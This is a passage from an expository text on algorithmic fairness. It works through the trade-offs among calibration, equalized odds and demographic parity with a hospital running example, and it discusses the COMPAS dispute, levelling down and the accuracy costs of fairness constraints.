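The theorems above rule out exact equality on several criteria at once, but few hospitals or regulators demand it. If they accept gaps of a few percentage points, a model can come close to meeting several criteria and keep some predictive power. How much it keeps depends mainly on how far apart the groups' base rates are.

### The price of approximate fairness

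Smola and Smola work out this price for demographic parity and equalized odds. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap in selection rates between the groups, and let $\rho$ be the gap in TPR or the gap in FPR, whichever is larger. For a yes-or-no decision, each group $g$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon+\rho\;\ge\;|p_A-p_B|\cdot|\text{TPR}_g-\text{FPR}_g|.$$

The last factor is the predictive signal. The result follows in one step from the identity that splits the selection-rate gap into three parts. The identity weights the TPR and FPR gaps by $p_A$ and $1-p_A$, which add up to one, so the two gaps together contribute at most $\rho$.

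In the running example, $\varepsilon=0.18$ and $\rho=0$, and the right side is $0.3\times0.6=0.18$. The hospitals' classifier therefore lies exactly on the bound, as does every decision with equal error rates.

If the hospitals want both $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ to be at most 5 points, $\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$ can be at most $0.10/0.30$, or about 0.33, compared with 0.6 now. If the base rates were only 10 points apart, the limit would be 1, which rules out nothing.

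The hospitals could easily reduce the unfairness while staying on the bound by using the model for a random half of their patients and turning the other half away, but few people would want this. The TPR would fall to 0.4 and the FPR to 0.1, and the selection rates would be 25% and 16%. This would halve the selection-rate gap but also the signal.

Smola and Smola also derive a minimum error rate for decisions that satisfy equalized odds. If $p$ is the base rate of both groups together, the share of wrong predictions is at least

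$$\min(p,1-p)\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{|p_A-p_B|}\right).$$

For the hospitals, $p=0.35$. With a selection-rate gap of 5 points and equal error rates, at least 29% of their predictions would be wrong, compared with 20% now. Turning everyone away would be wrong for 35% of patients.

### The frontier on real data

Smola and Smola find the best rule for a given score with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. In each group, the rule draws its threshold at random from the values that the score takes, and the program optimizes the probability of each threshold. The selection rate, TPR and FPR are averages over the possible thresholds, weighted by their probabilities, so they are linear in these probabilities. For each allowed amount of unfairness $\beta$, the program maximizes $\text{TPR}_g-\text{FPR}_g$ subject to $\varepsilon+\rho\le\beta$. The resulting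 rule is attribute-aware because each group has its own thresholds.

They computed this frontier for the Adult income data (men and women), COMPAS (Black and white defendants) and 2018 census income data from California (white and non-white respondents). The last column below follows from the bound.

| Dataset | Base-rate gap | Best signal in each group | Selection-rate gap with equal error rates at the best signal |
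|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19.9 points | 0.63 and 0.73 | 12.6 points |
| COMPAS | 13.2 points | 0.37 and 0.31 | 4.0 points |
| California | 8.6 points | 0.64 and 0.64 | 5.5 points |

On each dataset, the frontier follows the bound up to the best rule with equal error rates. In all 30 combinations of dataset and random split, that rule had the same signal as the best threshold rule for the group that was harder to predict. Equalizing the error rates therefore levelled down: it left this group's signal unchanged and lowered the other group's to match, from 0.73 to 0.63 on Adult. Any signal beyond that point comes only from the group that is easier to predict, and makes the error rates unequal.

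The rules held up fairly well on new data. Their unfairness was 1.09 times the bound on Adult and 1.005 times on the California data. On COMPAS it was 1.87 times, but the dataset is so small that even a rule at 2.4 times the bound would have passed the test. Exponentiated gradient, a standard in-processing method, came close to the frontier on Adult at tight tolerances. Most of the methods that try to remove group information from the features fell well short of the bound.

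### Nearly equal error rates and predictive values

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied another conflict, between equalized odds and predictive parity. They first used a grid of whole percentages to count the combinations of FPR, false negative rate and PPV that are arithmetically possible in two groups. Over all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations when the groups had to match exactly and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points. When the groups could differ by up to 5 points, many combinations were possible for base rates less than 20 points apart, especially near 50%.

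Such a count includes combinations that no real model could reach, so they also searched five real datasets, which gave 32 pairings of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute. For each pairing, an optimizer looked for a set of $k$ people to select. In the main results, 30% of the selections had to be errors, and all three statistics had to be nearly equal across groups. The optimizer found such a set for at least one value of $k$ in 29 of the 32 pairings.

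The share of people that could be selected varied widely between tasks. For a task about travel time, the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 21 points, and selecting 5% to 55% of people worked. For diabetes risk, the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, and only selecting 5% to 10% worked. For a German-language test in Ukraine, the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns, and no selection worked. Splitting people by both race and sex makes the largest base-rate gap at least as wide as splitting them by either alone, so it tends to leave fewer solutions.

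However, the optimizer used the true outcomes. The experiment proves that suitable lists of people exist, but a model has to find them from the features, and Bell and colleagues do not show how to train one that can.

Selecting few people also makes a tolerance in percentage points easier to meet, even if the selection is no fairer, because low rates can differ by only a few points. Suppose the hospitals had a better model and selected 125 A patients and 50 B patients, of whom 100 and 40 would have complications. The TPR is 20% and the PPV is 0.8 in both groups. The FPRs are 5% and 1.25%, which satisfies a 5-point tolerance, yet A patients without complications are still four times as likely to receive unnecessary follow-up. When a programme selects few people, a tolerance stated as a ratio is more informative than one stated as a difference.

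The position paper *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the experiments of Bell and colleagues as evidence that impossibility theorems often overstate the trade-offs in practice. That is reasonable when base rates differ by a few percentage points, as they did in many of the 32 pairings, but it doesn't help much with a gap like the hospitals'. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) use integer programming to adjust a trained model's decisions so that violations of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all small, and they report little loss of performance.

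A later result helps to explain why better models leave more room. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They prove that

$$\text{imbalance}+\text{miscalibration}=\text{MSE}\times\bigl[P(G=A\mid Y=1)-P(G=A\mid Y=0)\bigr].$$

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. The weights are largest where both groups are well represented. MSE is the mean squared error of the score. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the total unfairness budget.

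For the hospitals, group A makes up 71% of the patients with complications and 38% of those without, a difference of 0.33. The calibrated score from the running example has an MSE of 0.139, so its budget is 0.046, all of it imbalance. The hospitals could instead give every selected patient a score of 0.68 and every other patient 0.12, the complication rates for both groups combined. Because the error rates are equal, this would balance the average scores, but the score would be miscalibrated within each group. Its MSE would be 0.150, so its budget would be slightly larger at 0.050, all of it miscalibration.

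In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on COMPAS, fairness methods from two standard software libraries similarly tended to reduce one violation while increasing another, and the total grew as accuracy fell. The identity adds signed differences, so violations in opposite directions cancel, and the total can be small even when individual violations are large.

It also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. With a numerical outcome, the conflict can disappear. In another of their examples, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether the outcome is above one half, so it predicts 0.25 or 0.75. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and group membership is unrelated to the outcome within each half. The score is then both calibrated and balanced, even though it is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ.

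### Calibration with one equal error rate

One can keep calibration exact and drop one of the two conditions of equalized odds, instead of allowing small violations of everything. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) does this by making the score less informative for the group with the lower error. It calculates error rates directly from the scores. The generalized false positive rate is the average score of people without the outcome, and the generalized false negative rate is 1 minus the average score of people with it.

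Suppose group A has the lower error $e_A$ and group B has the higher error $e_B$. With probability $\alpha$, the method replaces an A patient's score with A's base rate. If $u_A$ is the error from giving every A patient the base rate, the errors become equal when

$$\alpha=\frac{e_B-e_A}{u_A-e_A}.$$

The scores remain calibrated because the patients who receive the base rate are a random sample of their group. The method works only if $e_B\le u_A$, since no calibrated score has a higher error than the uninformative one.

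The hospitals' score fails this condition. Its generalized false negative rates are 0.32 for A and 0.59 for B, but even an uninformative score for A has a rate of only 0.5, still below B's. Equalizing the generalized false positive rates also fails, because A's rate is 0.32 and B's is 0.15, which an uninformative score would raise only to 0.2.

Suppose better data lowered B's generalized false negative rate to 0.40. Then $\alpha=0.08/0.18$, so 44% of patients in A would receive a score of 0.5 whatever their symptoms. The gap in generalized false positive rates would grow. Patients without complications would have an average score of 0.40 in A, instead of 0.32, and 0.10 in B.

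Pleiss and colleagues object that their own method equalizes errors only by making the score worse for one group, and that it chooses at random whose information to ignore. A different method might spread the burden more evenly, but they prove that, if the original scores can't be improved, no method can achieve lower errors while keeping calibration and the equal error rate. Also equalizing a second, different combination of errors would require perfect prediction.

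On the Adult data, the method equalized the generalized false negative rates of men and women but widened the gap in false positive rates and raised the overall error. On a heart-disease dataset, a weighted sum of the two errors was almost equal between middle-aged and older adults, so little had to change. On the COMPAS data, no solution existed. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both.

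### Calibrated scores and equal errors in the decisions

A hospital that needs equal error rates only in its final decisions could also use the approach of Reich and Vijaykumar (2021). In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, they require the score to be calibrated within groups and the decisions based on it to satisfy equalized odds. They assume the decision-maker minimizes expected loss. If a false positive is $k$ times as bad as a false negative, the decision-maker selects everyone whose risk is at least $c=k/(k+1)$. Group membership adds no information to a calibrated score, so the cutoff is the same for both groups.

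A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with cutoff $c$ if, in each group, PPV is at least $c$ and the false omission rate is below $c$. One such score assigns each selected person their group's PPV and everyone else their group's false omission rate. The hospitals' score has this form. It assigns A patients 0.8 or 0.2 and B patients 0.5 or about 0.06, so any cutoff above 0.2 and up to 0.5 gives both groups the same error rates.

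To find out whether a solution exists, one looks for an FPR and a TPR that the model can reach in both groups and that satisfy

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}\ge\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p_B}{p_B},\qquad \frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}>\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p_A}{1-p_A},$$

where B has the lower base rate. At a cutoff of 0.4, the right sides are 2.67 and 1.5, and the hospitals' classifier has a value of 4 for both ratios. More informative features enlarge the set of solutions. With a very high or very low cutoff, the only solution may be to select nobody or everybody.

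Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm picks the pair of rates with the lowest loss, then changes the scores as little as possible to achieve it, partly at random. On COMPAS, with a cutoff of 0.54, it removed the error-rate gaps between Black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. This is consistent with the failure that Pleiss and colleagues found on the same data, because they tried to equalize an average over all scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar only had to equalize errors at one cutoff.

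They also simulated a lender who wants equal true positive rates for applicants with more and less education. An unconstrained model gave loans to 79.5% of the creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. The algorithm gave loans to 72.7% of the creditworthy applicants in each group, and the lender's loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Keeping the score calibrated added nothing to that loss. Deleting the sensitive features instead, a common approach, raised the loss to 0.591 and lowered the true positive rates to 60.3% for applicants with more education and 51.8% for those with less.

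Predictive values necessarily still differ between the groups. The guarantee also depends on the cutoff, so a doctor who used a different one could reintroduce the error gap. Reich and Vijaykumar's method can extend the guarantee to a range of cutoffs, but this leaves fewer possible solutions and makes the score less accurate.

### The COMPAS dispute

The public argument over COMPAS started with error rates. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica compared the tool's scores, which run from 1 to 10, with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, counting scores of 5 or more as "high risk". *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them.

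| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, among those with no new arrest (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among all defendants (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| New arrest, among those at high risk (PPV) | about 63% | about 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, even though the tool does not use race as an input. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that the score was calibrated, since defendants with the same score had new arrests at about the same rate regardless of race. The table supports the facts behind both positions. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be in the high-risk category, but defendants labeled high-risk had new arrests at nearly the same rate in both groups.

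The difference in base rates accounts for much of the gap in FPR, but not all of it. By Chouldechova's identity, if PPV and TPR had been equal across the two groups, the FPR would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because their TPR was also higher (72% against 52%). Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a calibrated version of the score could have led to equal error rates.

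### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Long argues that unequal error rates between groups are not unfair in themselves. Long's example is a lecturer who grades two sections of a course by the same standard. In both sections, 80% of the Bs are correct. In section 1, 20 of the 30 papers deserve an A, and 2 of the 10 Bs the lecturer gives are wrong. In section 2, 10 of the 30 papers deserve an A, and 4 of the 20 Bs are wrong. So 10% of the students who deserve an A get a B in section 1, compared with 40% in section 2.

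A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake. But according to Long, that student has no reason to wish to be in section 1, where the same lecturer would have read the paper the same way. Long argues that if nobody has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint of unfairness between groups. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, attribute a similar argument to the philosopher Brian Hedden and find it very persuasive.

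The example depends on the evidence being equally good in both sections. If the lecturer had lost some pages of the section 2 papers, a student there would have a good reason to prefer section 1, and the higher error rate would be a sign of the problem. Hospitals with poorer records for one group have the same problem. So unequal error rates can be a reason to investigate even if they don't prove unfairness.

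Long also considers officials using COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of a new arrest. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some would receive nothing while white defendants at the same risk were paid. This is a good argument against equalizing false positive rates in every setting. It is a weaker argument against choosing which error rate to equalize based on the decision, because in a benefit programme the people with a complaint are usually those who needed help and did not get it.

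One of Long's premises is too strong. Long states that a calibrated score with a single threshold always gives the group with the higher base rate a higher FPR, so equal rates require different thresholds. The running example is a counterexample because its score is calibrated and a single threshold of 0.4 gives both groups an FPR of 20%. The premise does hold for the original COMPAS scores, and Long would regard changing the scores as another way of changing the thresholds.

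The best-known defence of error-rate parity comes from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Loi and Heitz summarize her as arguing that predictive accuracy is mainly about what we should believe, while fairness is about how we act. Unequal error rates matter when they imply that wrongful punishment is treated as less serious, relative to wrongful release, for one group than for the other. Long would reply that the decision threshold reflects this weighting, and that error rates can differ even when the threshold is the same for everyone. Loi and Heitz consider the two positions compatible, because Hellman does not claim that fairness always requires equal error rates.

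Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If officials needlessly detain many people from one community, the harm to families and neighbourhoods may grow faster than the number of cases. Each further mistake then does more damage there, which would justify a higher threshold for detaining people from that group.

### Is calibration required?

Long defends calibration by arguing that a miscalibrated score works like a hidden double standard. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but a 60% risk for Black defendants, and judges who don't know this detain everyone with an 8. Among the defendants detained with that score, Black defendants have a 40% chance of being false positives and white defendants have a 20% chance. Pleiss and colleagues also worry that judges who do know the score is miscalibrated have a reason to take race into account when they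 read it.

Loi and Heitz reply that this argument holds only in some cases. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which requires, among other things, that a decision-maker treat people worse because they belong to a socially important group. In one of their cases, a recommender system's miscalibrated scores leave one group worse off on average, so the miscalibration is unfair. In the other, a decision-maker uses miscalibrated scores but the error rates are equal, which in that setting means neither group is worse off, so they don't consider the miscalibration unfair. People who define unfairness differently may disagree about the second case. Even Long allows that miscalibration could happen to produce the right thresholds when the groups need different ones.

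It is easier to agree that calibration is not enough. The hospitals could give every B patient a score of 0.2, which is calibrated because a fifth of them have complications. With a threshold of 0.4, no B patient would get a place, including the 200 who needed one, and a regulator who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Calibration and error rates both compare predictions with recorded outcomes. COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending, but the data contain only arrests. Long points out that if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score calibrated for arrests overstates their risk of reoffending.

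Demographic parity doesn't have this problem because it uses only the predictions. Bargh and colleagues say this is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on it when outcomes are missing or unreliable. Suppose half of the B patients have complications, but doctors record only 200 of the 500 cases. A perfect model would select half of each group and satisfy demographic parity. Measured against the records, its FPR would be 37.5% in B and zero in A, so an auditor who trusted the records would call it unfair.

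It is hard to know how much of a recorded gap is real. If the true complication rate in B were 30%, equal selection rates would still give places to the wrong number of people. Bargh and colleagues recommend examining the base rates before relying on demographic parity. To do this, a hospital could have doctors re-examine a random sample of patients from both groups. It could then use the corrected outcomes to estimate error rates and calibration.

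### Choosing for a particular decision

Once the outcomes are reasonably trustworthy, the choice depends on what the decision does to people. Long would begin with the harm from each kind of mistake, because those harms determine the threshold. If missing a complication is one and a half times as bad as giving someone a place they don't need, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is $1/(1+1.5)=0.4$. A group that suffers more from one kind of mistake may need its own threshold, justified by the difference in harm rather than the difference in base rates. Pretrial detention, for instance, may do more damage in Black communities.

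In the hospitals' follow-up programme, the patients the model misses bear most of the harm, which favours equal opportunity. Doctors who read the scores also need them to be calibrated, and Reich and Vijaykumar's conditions determine whether the hospitals can have both calibration and equal opportunity at their cutoff. Smola and Smola suggest that the priority is likely to be demographic parity in hiring and equalized odds in criminal justice.

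Bell and colleagues advise setting the acceptable gap in advance, with help from experts and the people affected. If the gap is still too large, the hospitals can collect more data or better features for the group with the higher error before they consider making the model worse for the other group. Pleiss and colleagues thought this was the most meaningful change for COMPAS, where it would mean improving predictions for Black defendants.

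## Why equalizing groups can lower accuracy, and when it does not

A hospital may have to change some of its model's decisions to meet the fairness criterion it has chosen. How much this lowers accuracy depends on which patients the changes affect.

Suppose the hospitals know each patient's true risk $r$, the share of patients with the same features who have a complication. Selecting the patient is right with probability $r$, and turning the patient away is right with probability $1-r$. The most accurate rule therefore selects everyone whose risk is above one half, in both groups. Reversing one of its decisions lowers the expected number of correct predictions by $|2r-1|$, so over the whole population

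$$\text{accuracy cost}=E\bigl[\,|2r(X)-1|\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{the decision changes}\}\,\bigr].$$

Reversing the decision for a patient with a risk of 0.55 lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.1, and reversing it for a patient with a risk of 0.95 lowers it by 0.9. Menon and Williamson (2017) derive a more general version in *The cost of fairness in classification*, where the two kinds of mistake can be weighted differently. The threshold is then some number $c$ other than 0.5, and the expected loss from each reversal is proportional to $|r-c|$.

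### From one threshold to one per group

Reversing decisions close to the threshold usually meets a fairness constraint with the least loss of accuracy, and it amounts to giving each group its own threshold. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves this for pretrial detention, where $r$ is the risk that a defendant commits a violent crime if released and $c$ is the expected number of crimes that must be prevented to justify detaining one person. Without a constraint, the best rule detains everyone with $r\ge c$. Demographic parity requires courts to detain the same share of each group, and the best way to do so is to detain the riskiest people in each. Each group's threshold is then the lowest risk among the people detained, which differs between groups.

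Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to a separate risk threshold for each group. If a court detains some low-risk defendants and releases higher-risk ones from the same group, releasing the low-risk defendants would lower the false positive rate enough for the court to detain a larger number of high-risk ones without exceeding the original rate. This would prevent more crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single threshold is also fair in one sense, because it holds everyone to the same standard regardless of race.

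Menon and Williamson's results show how far the thresholds move when a hospital accepts some disparity. Let $\pi$ be group A's share of all patients, and let $\lambda$ be the weight the hospital gives to reducing the gap in selection rates. The best thresholds are

$$c+\lambda(1-\pi)\ \text{ for group A},\qquad c-\lambda\pi\ \text{ for group B}.$$

With $c=0.5$, $\lambda=0.2$ and groups of equal size, the thresholds are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. If B makes up a tenth of the patients, the thresholds are 0.52 and 0.32. The smaller group's threshold moves further because changing its selection rate by one percentage point affects fewer people.

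If a rule cannot use group membership, the best threshold for a patient depends on the probability, given the patient's features, that the patient belongs to A. With equal group sizes and the same $\lambda$, this threshold is 0.58 for a patient who is 90% likely to be in A and 0.42 for one who is 10% likely to be. For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies the risk instead of shifting the threshold by a fixed amount, because a patient counts towards the true positive rate only in proportion to the risk. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends these corrections to several sensitive attributes and shows how to build them into training by giving each person's possible errors their own weights.

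Real models only estimate the risk, but Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score's error rates at every threshold are close to those of the true risk, the best equalized-odds rule based on that score is close to the best possible equalized-odds rule. On their credit-score data, a lender lost less than a quarter as much money under equal opportunity as under demographic parity.

### A lower bound from the base rates

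For demographic parity, the base rates alone set a minimum on the errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that the error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ must add up to at least the gap in base rates. In each group, the selection rate $q_g$ can differ from the base rate $p_g$ only because of mistakes, and demographic parity gives both groups the same selection rate $q$:

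$$|p_g-q_g|=\bigl|E[Y-\hat Y\mid G=g]\bigr|\le E\bigl[|Y-\hat Y|\mid G=g\bigr]=e_g,$$

$$q_A=q_B=q,$$

$$|p_A-p_B|\le|p_A-q|+|q-p_B|\le e_A+e_B.$$

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the gap or more. If the selection rates still differ by $\varepsilon$, the same argument shows that the two groups' error rates must sum to at least $|p_A-p_B|-\varepsilon$.

In the running example, the bound is 0.3, but the two groups' error rates already add up to $0.2+0.2=0.4$ before anyone changes a decision. The bound therefore doesn't show that demographic parity lowers the hospitals' accuracy, although the next calculation shows that it does. The bound is more informative for a better model. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, the error rates would add up to 0.2, so demographic parity would add at least 0.1 to the sum, or at least 5 percentage points to the overall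 error rate if the groups are the same size. With a perfect model, it would add at least 15 points.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment has the same limitation. In the Adult income data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a gap of 19.7 points. An ordinary neural network's error rates for men and women added up to 27.5 points. Zhao and Gordon then trained the network to make sex harder for a second network to predict. At one setting, this cut the gap in selection rates from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised the sum of the error rates to 29.5 points. The bound at that gap is only 16.5 points, so it can't account for the increase.

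### Equalizing selection rates in the running example

The hospitals select 500 A patients and 320 B patients. To reach demographic parity, they could turn away 180 of the selected A patients at random (36%) or accept 180 of the rejected B patients at random (about 26.5%).

| | Original | Turn away 180 A patients | Accept 180 more B patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate in each group | 50% and 32% | 32% | 50% |
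| Accuracy in A | 80% | 69.2% | 80% |
| Accuracy in B | 80% | 80% | 64.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 74.6% | 72.1% |
| Selected patients with complications | 560 | 416 | 571 |
| Selected patients without | 260 | 224 | 429 |

Turning away A patients loses less accuracy than selecting more B patients, and it is levelling down. Reversing a decision loses more accuracy the further the patient's risk is from one half. The selected A patients have a risk of 0.8, so each reversal loses 0.6 of a correct prediction on average. The rejected B patients have a risk of about 0.06, so each reversal loses 0.88.

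But accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, while the hospitals' threshold of 0.4 implies that missing a complication is 1.5 times as bad as giving someone an unnecessary place. Turning away the A patients takes places from 144 people who will have complications and spares 36 others unnecessary follow-up. Accepting more B patients reaches about 11 more people with complications and gives about 169 others a place they don't need. If one unnecessary place is one unit of harm, the first option adds 180 units and the second about 154. Accepting more B patients is better whenever the ratio is above about 1.33. A developer who minimizes the loss of accuracy could therefore choose levelling down even when the hospital's priorities favour accepting more B patients.

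With a more detailed score, either option would reduce accuracy less. Suppose the new score split the 500 selected A patients into 320 with a risk of 0.95 and 180 with a risk of about 0.53. If the hospitals raised A's threshold to exclude the 180 lower-risk patients, 96 patients with complications would lose their places and 84 others would avoid unnecessary follow-up. A's accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points, compared with 10.8 for the random choice. The random choice was the best available under the original score only because that score gave all 500 patients the same risk.

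### The levelling-down objection

Turning away 180 patients in A helps no one in B. The levelling-down objection holds that making some people worse off and nobody better off is not an improvement, even if it makes the groups more equal. The objection also applies to error-rate criteria when a hospital can close the gap only by doing worse for the better-served group.

If places are scarce, the hospitals could give the freed places to B patients. With 820 places in total, 90 would move from A to B. This would technically answer the objection that nobody gains, but it would help few people who need it. About 5 of the B patients who gained a place would have complications, compared with 72 of the A patients who lost one.

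Supporters of equality can reply more generally that levelling down is better for equality but worse overall. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, notes that the objection is aimed at people who value only equality, while most egalitarians also value the good being distributed, which here is medical care. Gustafsson argues that, on one measure of how bad inequality is, the objection still leaves equality with very little weight. A hospital might also have a duty to the groups it serves to equalize their rates, whether or not the more equal result is better. But it would still have to explain to 144 patients why that duty required turning them away.

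Hertweck, Heitz and Loi question the usual link between group fairness criteria and egalitarianism, because researchers often proposed a criterion first and added the egalitarian justification later. Without that link, a hospital can try to help the worse-off group without making equality its goal.

Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity and equalized odds by pointing to incentives. A company that has to meet either criterion loses money when it predicts badly for one group, so it has a reason to collect better data about that group. This argument is good for a lender, whose own profit falls, but weaker for the follow-up programme, because the patients who lose their places bear most of the harm. It also assumes that better data are available.

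### When the constraint changes nothing

Menon and Williamson prove that a fairness constraint does not lower accuracy if the best unconstrained rule already meets it. For example, the hospitals' classifier already satisfies equalized odds and is as accurate as any rule based on its score, so requiring equalized odds does not lower accuracy. (The selected B patients have a risk of exactly one half, so selecting them and rejecting them are equally accurate.) The best unconstrained rule is more likely to meet the constraint when the features that predict the outcome reveal little about group membership.

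Beyond that point, they show that the accuracy lost is a convex function of the fairness required, at least for measures such as the difference in selection rates. Each further point of disparity removed therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. These results assume that the recorded outcomes are correct and the features are fixed. If either assumption is dropped, requiring fairness can raise accuracy.

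### Biased records

In the earlier case, half of the B patients have complications, but doctors record only two fifths of those cases. If the risks in B are the same as in A, with half of the patients at 0.8 and half at 0.2, the recorded rates for the two halves of B are 0.32 and 0.08. Both are below one half, so a model trained for accuracy on these records turns away every B patient. Its accuracy in B is 80% measured against the records but only 50% measured against the true outcomes.

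If training also requires equal opportunity, a model that finds 80% of the complications in A must also find 80% of the recorded complications in B. The most accurate way to do this is to select the higher-risk B patients, as a model trained on the true outcomes would.

| | Accuracy by the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 80% in A, 80% in B | 80% in A, 50% in B |
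| With equal opportunity | 80% in A, 62% in B | 80% in A, 80% in B |

When the groups are equal in size, the constraint appears to lower overall accuracy by 9 points but actually raises it by 15. Testing the model on the same biased records would show only the 9-point drop.

The gain depends on several assumptions. The best rule for the true outcomes must satisfy the criterion, as it does here because the groups have the same risks. Doctors must also miss complications at random among the B patients who have them. If they mostly miss cases that the model rates as low risk, the recorded cases will make the model look better at finding complications in B than it is. The groups' relative sizes also matter. If B made up more than 62.5% of the patients, the most accurate way to satisfy equal opportunity in the records would be to turn everyone away, which would give both groups a true positive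 rate of zero.

Demographic parity would recover the correct rule in this example too, but only because the true base rates are equal. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which accounting for bias in the data improved both accuracy and fairness.

### Too little information about one group

A model can also do worse for a group because it has few training examples from that group or because its features predict the group's risk poorly. Suppose the hospitals' records for B were poorer, so that the model had a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2 there. Its accuracy would be 80% in A, 76% in B, and 78% overall. The hospitals could equalize the true positive rates, and so achieve equal opportunity, by turning away a quarter of the selected A patients at random. This would lower accuracy to 72.5% in A and 74.3% overall. They could also equalize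 the rates by improving B's records until the model found 80% of the complications there, which would raise accuracy to 80% both in B and overall.

Collecting more data works only if the missing information exists and the hospitals can obtain it. Adding B patients to the training data will help if the features relate to risk differently in B than in A, because A's records then can't substitute for B's. If nothing a doctor could measure predicts the complications, more data will not close the gap.

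Whether equalizing groups lowers accuracy also depends on the fairness criterion. Better information moves a model towards perfect prediction, which equalizes error rates but widens the gap in selection rates, to 30 percentage points for the hospitals. A hospital that wants equal selection rates (demographic parity) therefore can't expect better data to remove the conflict with accuracy.

Some fairness rules limit the information a decision can use. *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, a 2023 paper, accepts that there may be good reasons to exclude race from medical diagnosis, such as guarding against biological determinism, but warns that doing so leads to poorer treatment for patients in every group.

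### What the best trade-offs look like

With correct outcomes and fixed features, the rules that best combine fairness and performance form the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other rule does better on one without doing worse on the other. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes this frontier for yes-or-no decisions. The decision-maker and the person affected each assign a value to every combination of decision and outcome. A fairness score then compares the average benefit in each group, either for everyone or only for people with a given outcome or decision.

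Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the frontier applies a fixed threshold to the true probability in each group. This holds for both partial and complete fairness, however the developer builds the model. Earlier theorems covered fewer criteria, and most applied only to exact equality. The new theorem also covers other goals, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible.

However, a fairness goal can reverse the threshold. In one example, a treatment has a value of 1 to people who have a disease and −1 to people who do not, because of severe side effects. The decision-maker gains 1 from treating someone who has the disease and loses 0.5 from treating someone who doesn't. Without a fairness goal, the best rule treats everyone whose probability of disease is above one third. When the groups' average benefits must differ by less than 0.18, the best rule for one group treats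 only people whose probability of disease is below a threshold, which withholds treatment from those most likely to benefit.

This is an extreme form of levelling down. The rule lowers the better-off group's average benefit at the smallest loss to the decision-maker. Withholding treatment from a person certain to have the disease lowers the group's total benefit by 1, and the decision-maker loses 1. For a person with a probability of 0.6, the benefit falls by only 0.2 and the decision-maker loses 0.4, which is twice the loss per unit of benefit removed. The rule therefore withholds treatment first from the people who need it most. This would achieve nothing if the goal were to maximize the benefit of the worst-off group, because harming one group does not help the other.

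The frontier's position depends on how risk is distributed within each group, so a regulator could estimate it without a good prediction for every individual. The theorem assumes that the rule can treat the groups separately. It also covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds.

### Models that fall short of the frontier

Only a model already on the frontier between accuracy and fairness has to lose accuracy to become fairer. Wilms and Heitz compared their thresholds with an existing in-processing method on the Adult data. They trained a simple logistic regression model without the sensitive attribute and used that attribute only to set the thresholds. This gave higher accuracy than the in-processing method at every level of disparity they plotted. Part of the advantage did not come from using group membership. Even at the point of highest accuracy, where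 both groups should have the same threshold, the in-processing method blurred the threshold and lost accuracy. Someone using that method could therefore have improved both accuracy and fairness by switching.

Smith and colleagues found a much larger case in American property taxes. Local assessors estimate each home's value, and the tax depends on the estimate. Because most assessors have sparse data, their estimates fall too close to the local average, which overtaxes cheap homes and undertaxes expensive ones. Smith and colleagues used 26 million sales from 2,844 counties and trained prediction models for individual counties. Adding property features usually made the estimates more accurate, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time.

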